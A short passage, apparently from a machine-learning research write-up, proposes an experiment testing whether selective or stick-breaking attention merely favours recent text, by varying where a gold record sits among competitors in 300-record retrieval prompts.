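A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with each design and give them Ghaffari and colleagues' 300-record prompts, placing the gold record before its closest competitors in some prompts and after them in others. If selective or stick-breaking attention only favours newer text, its advantage should disappear or reverse when the gold record comes before those competitors. For the sharper functions, the order should matter less than whether the gold record already has the highest score.
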